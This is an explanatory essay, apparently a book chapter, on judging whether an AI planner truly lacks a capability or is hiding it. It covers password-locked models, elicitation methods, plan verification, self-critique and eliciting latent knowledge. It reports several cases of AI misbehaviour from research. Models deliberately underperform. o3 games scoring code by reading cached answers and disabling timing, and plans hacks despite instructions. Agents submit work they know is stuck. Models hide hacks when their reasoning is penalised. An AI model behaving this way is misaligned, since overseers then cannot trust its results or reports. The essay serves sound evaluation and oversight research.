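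On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked performance in the others, even when every subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model that often made mistakes raised performance above that model's level, but not to the hidden level, however many examples the researchers used. This is a problem for planners that may be better than their supervisors, because nobody can write demonstrations as good as the plans they hope to find.

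The alternative, reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong score, recovered most of the coding ability because the locked model's weak answers were sometimes right and training could reinforce those. It did much worse on maths, where the weak answers were so bad that there was little to reinforce.

These 2024 models may also have been easier to unlock than natural ones, because the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into them shortly before hiding it. When they locked toy models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

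More recent work intervenes inside the network. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set one coordinate of a model's internal activity to its value in an honest reference. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and honest performance, about the same as fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) switches off the attention heads (small components that move information between words) whose connections change most when a model underperforms. This also recovers hidden ability and hardly affects honest performance.

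### When elicitation fails

If a model still proposes no good plans after all this, perhaps nobody has found the right method, which was also the caveat to the Codex test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its results as a conservative lower bound for this reason, even though the models had large budgets and repeated chances to resubmit.

Le and colleagues found that their models' accuracy stayed at the locked level until the adjusted coordinate crossed a threshold close to its honest value, and only then recovered. An intervention that moves the coordinate most of the way to the threshold therefore produces the same accuracy as no intervention, so a researcher who sees no improvement can't tell that a slightly stronger one would work. They think this is why an earlier method, which adds a fixed amount to a model's internal activity, often failed on models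 that fine-tuning could unlock. The coordinate also differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so a method that works on one kind of hidden ability may miss another.

A strong case that a model is incapable of planning a task needs other evidence, and the best source is the model's training data. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models in an artificial world and controlled all the planning data. Models trained only on individual skills struggled to combine them into long plans, but a small amount of long-plan data helped substantially. If testers know that a model was never trained on anything like the required plan, and sampling, prompting and fine-tuning all fail, they can reasonably conclude that the model cannot produce it, though few people outside an AI company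 know what its models were trained on.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

A planner that proposes better plans after reinforcement learning may have gained a new ability, or it may be using an ability it already had more often. Researchers have argued about which is more common since Yue and colleagues compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions on maths, coding and visual problems with checkable answers.

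The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained versions produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes solutions the base model can already produce more frequent, and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, widened the range.

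The narrowing happens because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct sample therefore offers no success to learn from. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also found that learning to solve some problems lowers the chance of solving others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling total can hide real gains. They followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter maths model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Training typically draws about eight attempts per problem, and a single success in eight suggests a *p* of around 1/8. At that rate, 256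 attempts are almost certain to include a success, since 1 − (7/8)^256 is practically 1. More training on the problem cannot make it any more solvable within 256 attempts, but it keeps narrowing the model's output. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more problems on hard benchmarks than the base model did, with 256 attempts at each.

However, a model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable before training, but only rarely. Maze navigation gives clearer evidence. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), the base model solved no mazes of five or more steps even with 512 attempts, and training extended its reach from two steps to about six. *KARL* (2026) also found that agents trained by reinforcement learning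 improved at every number of attempts, including on questions they had never solved before.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step of a 20-step plan right 60% of the time, it completes the plan about once in 27,000 attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it completes the plan on more than a third of single attempts. The model has learned no new step, but it can now produce plans that were impractical to find by sampling before. So for long plans, making existing abilities more reliable can amount to adding a new one.

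Controlled experiments by Men and colleagues support the same conclusion. Whether reinforcement learning helped depended on the length of the plans and the quality of the earlier training data. In some cases it was unnecessary, in some it was effective, and in others it could not help because the model had learned too little for it to build on.

The narrowing also occurs in agents. Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models with their fully trained versions on three agent benchmarks. On an online shopping benchmark, training raised the share of tasks that one 31-billion-parameter model solved on all 128 attempts from 0% to 26%, and the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers had not disclosed their training data and the researchers left the models' extended reasoning switched off.

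In a more controlled test on a box-pushing puzzle, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a model's single-attempt success rate from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its success rate within 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55%. Much of that loss was avoidable, because a variant that sampled more varied attempts on puzzles the model kept failing reached 61.1% on a single attempt and 69.7% within 128.

Earlier versions of the model are therefore worth keeping for diagnosis. If a hundred samples from the deployed planner contain no sound server change, but a hundred from the version before reinforcement learning contain three, the failure comes from the reinforcement learning and not from the limits of the original model. These experiments all rewarded answers that a program could check, but training on engineers' ratings that favour quick fixes could make careful fixes rare in the same way. Sampling each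 saved version on the same tasks would show when careful fixes started to become rarer.

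## When the model cannot judge its own plans

A planner that sometimes writes a sound server change may still be unable to tell it from a faulty one. If engineers ask such a planner what the faulty change would do, its forecast is wrong, and asking again doesn't help. This inability is a capability failure, but a few bad judgements are not enough to establish it.

### What judging a plan involves

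Computer scientists who study automated planning have an exact definition of a valid plan, which Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) set out in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Carrying out action *a* in state *s* gives the new state

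succ(s, a) = (s minus the facts that a makes false) plus the facts that a makes true.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and the last state satisfies the goal. To check a plan, you start from the initial state, test the preconditions of the next action, work out the new state, and repeat until the plan ends.

Suppose a company has three servers, A, B and C. Each can handle 40,000 connections, and customers are using 70,000. The goal is to have all three running new software, and installing it means taking a server offline. Throughout the work, the servers still online must be able to handle all the connections. The planner proposes this:

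| Step | Servers online | Room for connections |
|---|---|---|
| Take A offline | B, C | 80,000 |
| Take B offline | C | 40,000 |
| Update A and B, bring both back | A, B, C | 120,000 |
| Take C offline | A, B | 80,000 |
| Update C, bring it back | A, B, C | 120,000 |

Every step of the plan is feasible, and the plan ends with all three servers updated and online, so it would pass a check of its final state. But after the second step, only server C is online to handle 70,000 connections. Updating the servers one at a time avoids this because two always stay online.

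At a peak of 90,000 connections, even the careful plan fails, because any plan has to take at least one server offline, which leaves capacity for only 80,000. The planner should answer that no acceptable plan exists.

All of this assumes that someone wrote the condition down. A restarted server might also come back with an empty cache and flood a database with requests. If the problem description doesn't mention caches, a checker can apply the definition perfectly and still approve a plan that brings the database down.

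Even keeping track of the state can be hard for a neural network. If a plan can only switch on servers that are off, and only switch off servers that are on, a network can tell whether server A is running by counting how often it was switched on and off. If the plan may also switch on a server that is already running, counting is not enough, and the network has to find the last action that affected A. Sarrof and colleagues proved that transformers can learn from short plans to check much longer ones when counting is enough. For some problems where it is not, their theory predicts that transformers will not learn to do this. A model may therefore judge plans well in one domain and badly in another that looks much the same.

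### Why checking looks easier than planning

Many proposals for supervising AI assume that judging work is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of software bugs. People are bad at finding the bugs in a large program, but if a language model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check.

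Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, formalizes the difference between checking an answer and finding one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. For example, a computer can check that no two neighbouring regions on a map share a colour by looking at each border, but finding a colouring that uses only a few colours may take a very long search. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

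In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that checking an answer seems easier than producing one because people have selected problems whose answers are easy to check. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

A commenter under the post replied that a reviewer can send back anything too obscure to check. This works if clear solutions exist and the planner can find them, and it works better if the planner also has to give its reasons. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as such a product is hard unless whoever multiplied them also supplies the primes. Christiano's hope for explicability is similar, since the overseer checks an explanation together with the plan.

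Another comment, closer to the problem with server changes, compares looking for a hidden harmful message in a plan to problems in co-NP, the class for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is *no*. A single mix of traffic and maintenance that locks up the servers shows that a change is faulty, but showing that it is sound requires ruling out every such mix. Leike's method helps when the model reports a bug, but the engineers learn much less when it reports none.

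Engineers can't list everything they would need to rule out in a real plan. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes every checker as only a proxy for what people intend, because people never specify their intentions fully. The complexity-theory analogy assumes a complete statement of the problem, which an open-ended forecast of a plan's effects doesn't have.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

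Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested self-checking in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. They doubted that the complexity argument applied to language models, because if a model mostly retrieves things that resemble its training data, it doesn't matter how much computation the check should take.

GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query, and tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the judge with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The tasks were the number puzzle Game of 24, graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), stacking blocks, and a "mystery" version of block stacking with the same logic but misleading names.

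| Task (100 cases each) | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker reports first error | 15 fresh attempts, sound checker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism made three of the four results worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. In a separate count of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct mystery plans. Its overall accuracy on the mystery plans was 79.6%, but 397 of the 500 plans were wrong, so a critic that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%.

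GPT-4 rejected only 15% of the correct plans on ordinary Blocksworld. The version with misleading names has the same logic, so the names accounted for most of GPT-4's trouble there. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equaled 24 and then marked it wrong, so an inability to do the arithmetic doesn't easily explain those errors.

The sound checker rejected no correct answers, so every remaining failure came from the proposals. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback hardly mattered and that the gains came from making many guesses and checking them reliably. That fits three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong.

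*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, turns this into a general design in which a language model proposes plans and a bank of outside critics tests them. "Hard" critics check correctness, using a validation program, a simulator or unit tests. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt, and the system outputs a plan only when all the hard critics accept it. People help write the domain model and clarify each problem, but they do not guide the planner through its attempts.

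Within 15 rounds, feedback from the critics raised success to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery domain, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model proposed too few plausible plans. The guarantee covers only what the critics' model of the world includes, so a validator whose model omitted caches would have approved the plan that brings down the database.

Corrêa and colleagues found that the best language models now rival dedicated planning programs, so the claim that language models can't plan is out of date. The advice to use an outside checker holds up better. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) used a validator to train a model to reason about each step of a plan, and left self-critique to future work.

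### Agents tested against a hidden model

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports a more detailed test. The test used 50 tasks described in ordinary language, each backed by a formal model that determined whether every action was possible, whether the plan reached the goal, and whether any plan existed. One of the five domains involved assigning traffic to servers of limited capacity. Ten tasks had no solution.

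Four language models attempted the tasks in two ways. Offline, the model read the description and wrote a whole plan. Online, it acted as an agent that could inspect the current state or change it. One impossible action ended an online attempt, which was no harsher than the offline rule, since an offline plan with an impossible action also failed.

The best offline set-up, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, while the best online set-up, also GPT-4o, solved 16. An online agent can always match an offline planner by collecting the full description in four calls, writing a plan and carrying it out, and the call budget left room for this. GPT-4o therefore failed online on at least 15 tasks that it could solve offline, and those failures are not evidence that it was unable to solve them.

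Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh inspection of the state, and impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks. This explains why the option to inspect the state didn't help the agents, but not why they did worse than offline planners, which couldn't inspect it at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time, before they had a complete plan, based on beliefs they seldom checked. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

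The researchers also tried adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed every proposed action. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state, so if the agent had lost track of which servers were full, the critic had no other information with which to correct the mistake. Rejected proposals also used up the call budget, and 15% of attempts ran out of calls, up from 0.6% without the critic. The researchers recommend a validator that blocks impossible actions before they happen, but they have not tested whether agents would recover after being blocked.

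### Recognising that no plan will work

The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and agents with a critic never did. Thirteen of the 22 offline successes came from a single task in which a robot had no usable gripper.

The models made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable task impossible, only once in 1,440 attempts. This makes the low detection rate harder to interpret, because the same pattern would appear whether a model can't tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones or can partly tell but nearly always tries anyway. Showing the model a solvable and an unsolvable version of the same task, and asking which is which, would help distinguish these explanations.

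Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without extended reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. But newer agents still have the problem. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) measured how often agents kept going on tasks they could not complete with their tools. On one of its four benchmarks, the rate ranged from 25.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 99.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stopping early also greatly reduced computation.

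How readily a model refuses an impossible task also depends on why the task is impossible. Models refuse contradictory requests more readily than incomplete ones, and Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and many open models also did poorly when they lacked a necessary tool, often continuing as if they had it. A planner might therefore refuse two conflicting instructions about maintenance but not notice that it lacks the maintenance schedule.

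### The generation–verification gap

The generation–verification gap is the amount by which a model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Measuring it takes some care, because a model can get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, first calculate

V = (1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected),

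where α is the proportion of proposed answers that are wrong. They then subtract the score for always giving the likelier verdict, which is the larger of α and 1 − α.

Suppose a supervisor model accepts 90% of sound server changes and rejects 70% of faulty ones. If half of all changes are faulty, its accuracy V is 0.8, which is 0.3 better than guessing. If only a tenth are faulty, V is 0.88, slightly worse than the 0.9 for approving everything. Judged by accuracy alone, the supervisor would then look useless, but the company might still want it because an outage does far more harm than a needless rejection.

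To know exactly what each model had seen, Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. More training usually closed this gap, but the ordinary measure of training progress did not show when it opened or closed. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the original facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

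When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A planner with the same problem could write changes that fit this month's maintenance schedule and still approve a change that only made sense under last month's.

Recalling a fact is much simpler than judging a plan. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to judging a plan. They had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and examined three influences on how well the models did this.

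Checkers were more likely to accept a correct solution when the problem was easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on whether they caught a wrong one. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which gives a checker little advantage over a solver. In 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake.

The strength of the model that wrote a solution mainly affected whether a checker caught the errors in it. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned from it consistently. A faulty plan from a good planner is likely to look sound for the same reason.

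Better problem-solvers were usually better checkers. Checking accuracy improved steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard maths problems it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one therefore helped least when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when a strong model had written the solutions.

### Better at planning than at foreseeing effects

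A planner would have what Christiano called "a differential capabilities problem" if it were better at reaching goals or winning approval than at foreseeing what its plans will do. For example, it might have learned from thousands of examples what good server changes look like, and so produce convincing ones, but be unable to work out how any of them would behave under load.

In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, the published transcript of their debate, Alfour worried that overseers who could judge plans covering a day would approve a plan covering years that they couldn't properly assess. Christiano replied that whatever let the planner plan further ahead should also help the supervisor model. His examples include deduction, and taking a procedure that works for a few steps and repeating it for many more. He added that developers would train for good judgement.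 Alfour answered that the order of training matters, and that he did not know how to make sure good judgement came before dangerous ability.

Christiano's argument is strong for general knowledge of the world but weaker for skills that depend on different feedback. The planner gets a rating for every sampled change within hours, but the outage that would correct a bad forecast comes three months later, if at all. The experiments by Davidson and colleagues also show that two abilities in the same network don't always develop together, though in their case recognising was ahead of producing.

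Zhou and colleagues found that models became better at solving problems without becoming much better at judging the hard ones. This is probably the closest thing here to a measured differential, but the problems had fixed answers, and none involved forecasting a plan's effects.

### Testing for inability

Before concluding that the planner can't foresee a lock-up, the company should try to get the forecast out of it in several ways.

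| What to change | For the server planner | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Ask for a verdict, the load after each step, the sounder of two changes, or conditions that would break this one | The original question failed to bring out an ability the model had |
| The tools | Let it inspect the servers, calculate, or run a traffic simulator | The model can judge with that tool, which the company could then provide |
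| The incentive | Tell it that half the changes are faulty, and reward accurate forecasts instead of approvals | The model had been disposed to give reassuring answers |
| The training | Fine-tune it on a modest number of past changes with known results, then test it on new ones | The ability was probably there but hard to elicit |

The test set should include sound changes as well as faulty ones, and the company should count separately the faulty changes the model approves and the sound ones it rejects. Otherwise a critic that rejects everything, as GPT-4 nearly did with the mystery plans, could seem to predict every lock-up. The model's input also has to include the relevant facts. If the maintenance schedule is left out, a wrong forecast shows only that the model lacked information.

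Tool use needs a separate comparison. If the simulator reports the lock-up and the model only repeats it, most of the forecasting ability belongs to the simulator. The model contributes something important when it has to decide which mix of traffic and maintenance to simulate and picks the dangerous one.

Clear success on new cases under any of these conditions counts against a general inability, and the company should then ask why the engineers didn't get the same answer during the review. Failure supports inability only weakly if it occurs under one condition, and more strongly if it occurs under all of them. The case is stronger still if the model passes the same tests on simpler questions, such as whether two servers have room for 70,000 connections. That would show that it understood the questions and was trying to answer them, so its failure on lock-ups would be harder to blame on how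 the company asked.

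## When the model knows of a flaw and the supervisors do not learn it

Suppose the software company fine-tunes the supervisor model on a few dozen past changes, asks about the faulty one again, and this time gets a correct forecast of the lock-up. Such a quick improvement suggests that, during the review, the network already had most of what it needed to predict the lock-up. The company now has to find out why the engineers got a reassuring answer when they asked during that review.

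Christiano told Alfour that his own work concentrated on this gap. Saying that a network "knows" about the lock-up means only that the network represents the lock-up internally or that its proposals depend on it. The network's answers may never mention the lock-up, even if it isn't hiding anything.

### The guarded vault

A year before that debate, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The diamond is in a vault full of sensors and machinery that nobody can operate by hand. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

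Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. Some sequences that end with a diamond on screen stop the thief, while others make the camera show a false picture or let the thief swap the diamond for a fake. People give them all the same rating because the videos look the same.

The predictor has to take the hacking into account to predict that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond. If people could extract the predictor's existing information about whether the diamond is still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. The question is about the physical world, so nobody needs to settle what the system "wants" or whether it is lying.

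More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it makes sense to install them. But they don't want to depend on cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor, and because it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

The obvious approach is to train the network to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation just as the supervisor model shares the planner's. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell what the answer is.

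This training might produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

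| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| Nobody touches it, but a shadow misleads the person | Stolen | Safe | Stolen |

The translator and the simulator give the same answers when people judge correctly, so the training data only distinguishes between them when people make mistakes, and then it favours the simulator, which repeats those mistakes. If engineers check 1,000 forecasts and mislabel 20, a perfect translator disagrees with 20 of their labels and a perfect simulator disagrees with none.

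Christiano argues that training would favour reporting the planner's beliefs. The weak point in this argument is that, on human-checked answers, a model that perfectly simulates the human never scores worse than one that reports those beliefs, and it scores better wherever the human was wrong.

Training won't necessarily produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible way for training to go wrong was enough reason to keep looking. In 2021 they hoped that within a year they would make significant progress, or at least know clearly why the problem was hard. A year later, Christiano still described it to Alfour as the focus of his work.

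One proposal uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a world where the diamond is safe and another where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason.

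The results of past changes are the software company's one source of labels that doesn't depend on what its engineers believe. A supervisor model trained on those results isn't rewarded for copying the engineers' mistakes. But the company has results only for changes it put into service, and it can't collect them for plans that would be too harmful to try.

### What critiques leave out

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tried to measure the gap, using language models that are now several generations old. They had the models summarise a particular aspect of a story or article and then criticise the summaries. In one example, a summary gave the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story is set in the video game Minecraft.

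They trained each model on both jobs together, along with several related ones, such as judging yes or no whether a summary contained a flaw. They wanted the writer and the critic to be equally capable, so that any mistake the writer "knows about" would also be available to the critic. This is close to Christiano's shared network, although these models learned from human demonstrations rather than from rewards.

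The critiques did help people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked paid raters to list the flaws in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. With this help, the raters found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

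People shown more criticisms might just accept more bad ones, so the researchers also used summaries in which the human writers had deliberately planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The researchers considered about the same share of the listed criticisms valid in both cases, 71% and 73%. So the help did make raters better at finding flaws, although they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

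To see whether the models could tell that a summary was bad without being able to explain why, Saunders and colleagues compared three quantities:

- G, for generator, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discriminator, is the average quality when the model writes N answers and its own yes-or-no verdicts pick the best.
- C, for critique, is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each of the N answers, and the choice depends on how serious a human finds the flaws it points out.

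This is best-of-N sampling with two different judges, and the main experiments used N = 2. It tests whether the model can tell apart two answers to the same question. Counting correct verdicts is a weaker test, because a model could get many verdicts right just by noticing which questions are hard.

Suppose 40% of a planner's server changes are sound, so G is 40%. If it proposes changes in pairs, both are sound in 16% of pairs and exactly one is in 48%. If the model's verdicts pick the sound change in 80% of those mixed pairs, then

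D = 16% + 0.8 × 48% ≈ 54%.

If engineers who rely on the model's critiques pick the sound change in only 60% of the mixed pairs, then

C = 16% + 0.6 × 48% ≈ 45%.

The critique–discriminator gap is the difference between D and C, about 10 percentage points here. It measures how much better the choices would be if the critiques conveyed everything the verdicts depend on.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Critiquing a 3-SAT answer means naming a clause that fails. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

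The gap can be negative without the models explaining more than they knew. A model can offer a critique it has little confidence in, and a checker then determines whether it is right, which gives C a small amount of extra searching that D doesn't get. On RACE, pointing to a wrong answer and correcting it was also easier than deciding whether the set of answers contained a mistake at all.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to fault. But for summaries, the gap between what the models knew and what they included in critiques stayed about the same at every size. The gap may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, and it grew on RACE. Saunders and colleagues concluded that larger models still had relevant knowledge that they did not put into critiques.

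They point out that a positive gap can also have a less interesting cause. The model might recognise a rater's writing style and learn that this rater's summaries tend to be poor. Its verdict would then be right even though it hadn't detected any particular flaw, so it would have nothing to put in a critique. A server model could similarly reject a change because it came in late on a Friday.

The summaries also had no objective measure of quality. The reference value came from the same kind of people whose mistakes the experiment was meant to catch, and these raters agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing two answers or two critiques. A misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. The four artificial tasks avoid this problem because a program can check both the answers and the critiques. The 3-SAT result is therefore cleaner evidence of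 a gap, although 3-SAT is much further from real plans than summarization is.

### Asking a model about its own shortcuts

A more direct test is to catch a model doing something wrong and ask it whether the user wanted that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The code o3 wrote instead searched the running test's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step needed to time the program properly, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

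The researchers then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. But on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user intended, so it seems to have recognised some of its shortcuts and not others.

On another task, METR also told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most of the 20 runs for each one. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived. If o3 had simply misunderstood what people wanted, these instructions should have helped.

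The hacks occurred in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but o3 hacked in every run of one research task. In the set that included this task, the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have made it easier to find a way around it.

In these cases, o3 described the shortcut in both its code comments and its written reasoning. The automatic score was wrong because the scoring program checked only the answer and the time. An overseer who read the transcript would have learned of the flaw, so the remedy is to read it, or have another model read it, before giving a rating.

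o3 also gave the ten answers after writing the plan, with the plan in front of it. They show that it could recognise the plan as cheating when asked, but not that this recognition played any part in writing it. An engineer may likewise miss a mistake while typing and see it as soon as a colleague points to it. In one task that METR left out of its count, the instructions allowed only a few operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they were breaking the rule to score higher or had lost track of it.

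Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because any recognition of a flaw comes before the action. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used programming and database tasks that good models can do, with three to five essential pieces of information removed or obscured in each. The agents could ask a simulated human for the missing pieces. The experimenters knew exactly what was missing, and an agent that never asked could hardly ever pass.

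With three attempts per database task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5.3%. The transcripts suggest that the models failed for different reasons. In 45% of the Claude failures that the study classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, and most of their reasoning failures on the database tasks came from confident wrong beliefs.

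Claude's 45% is a share of one category of failures, and a language model classified the failures. Still, these are fairly clear cases of unreported knowledge, because the agent could have told someone about the problem and didn't. A GPT agent that never detected the gap had nothing to report, so it is closer to a model that cannot judge its own work.

Training can make agents raise such problems more often. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question about something that was missing, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. The reward worked because the experimenters had created the gaps and could check every question against a list, whereas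 the engineers have no list of the flaws in a new server change.

### Penalising what the model writes

Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, even when the reasoning reveals that the model is taking shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates why with the result of the small training run described earlier, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also penalised reasoning that mentioned them.

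The model wrote less about hacking and left more of its hacks unmentioned. Suppose the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the solution features associated with hacking did. Then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number an overseer could have found by reading what the model wrote would have fallen from about 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because those features are a sign of hacking, not a count of hacks.

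The comparable run without the penalty is good evidence about what caused the silence. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since a hackable reward may encourage hacking by itself.

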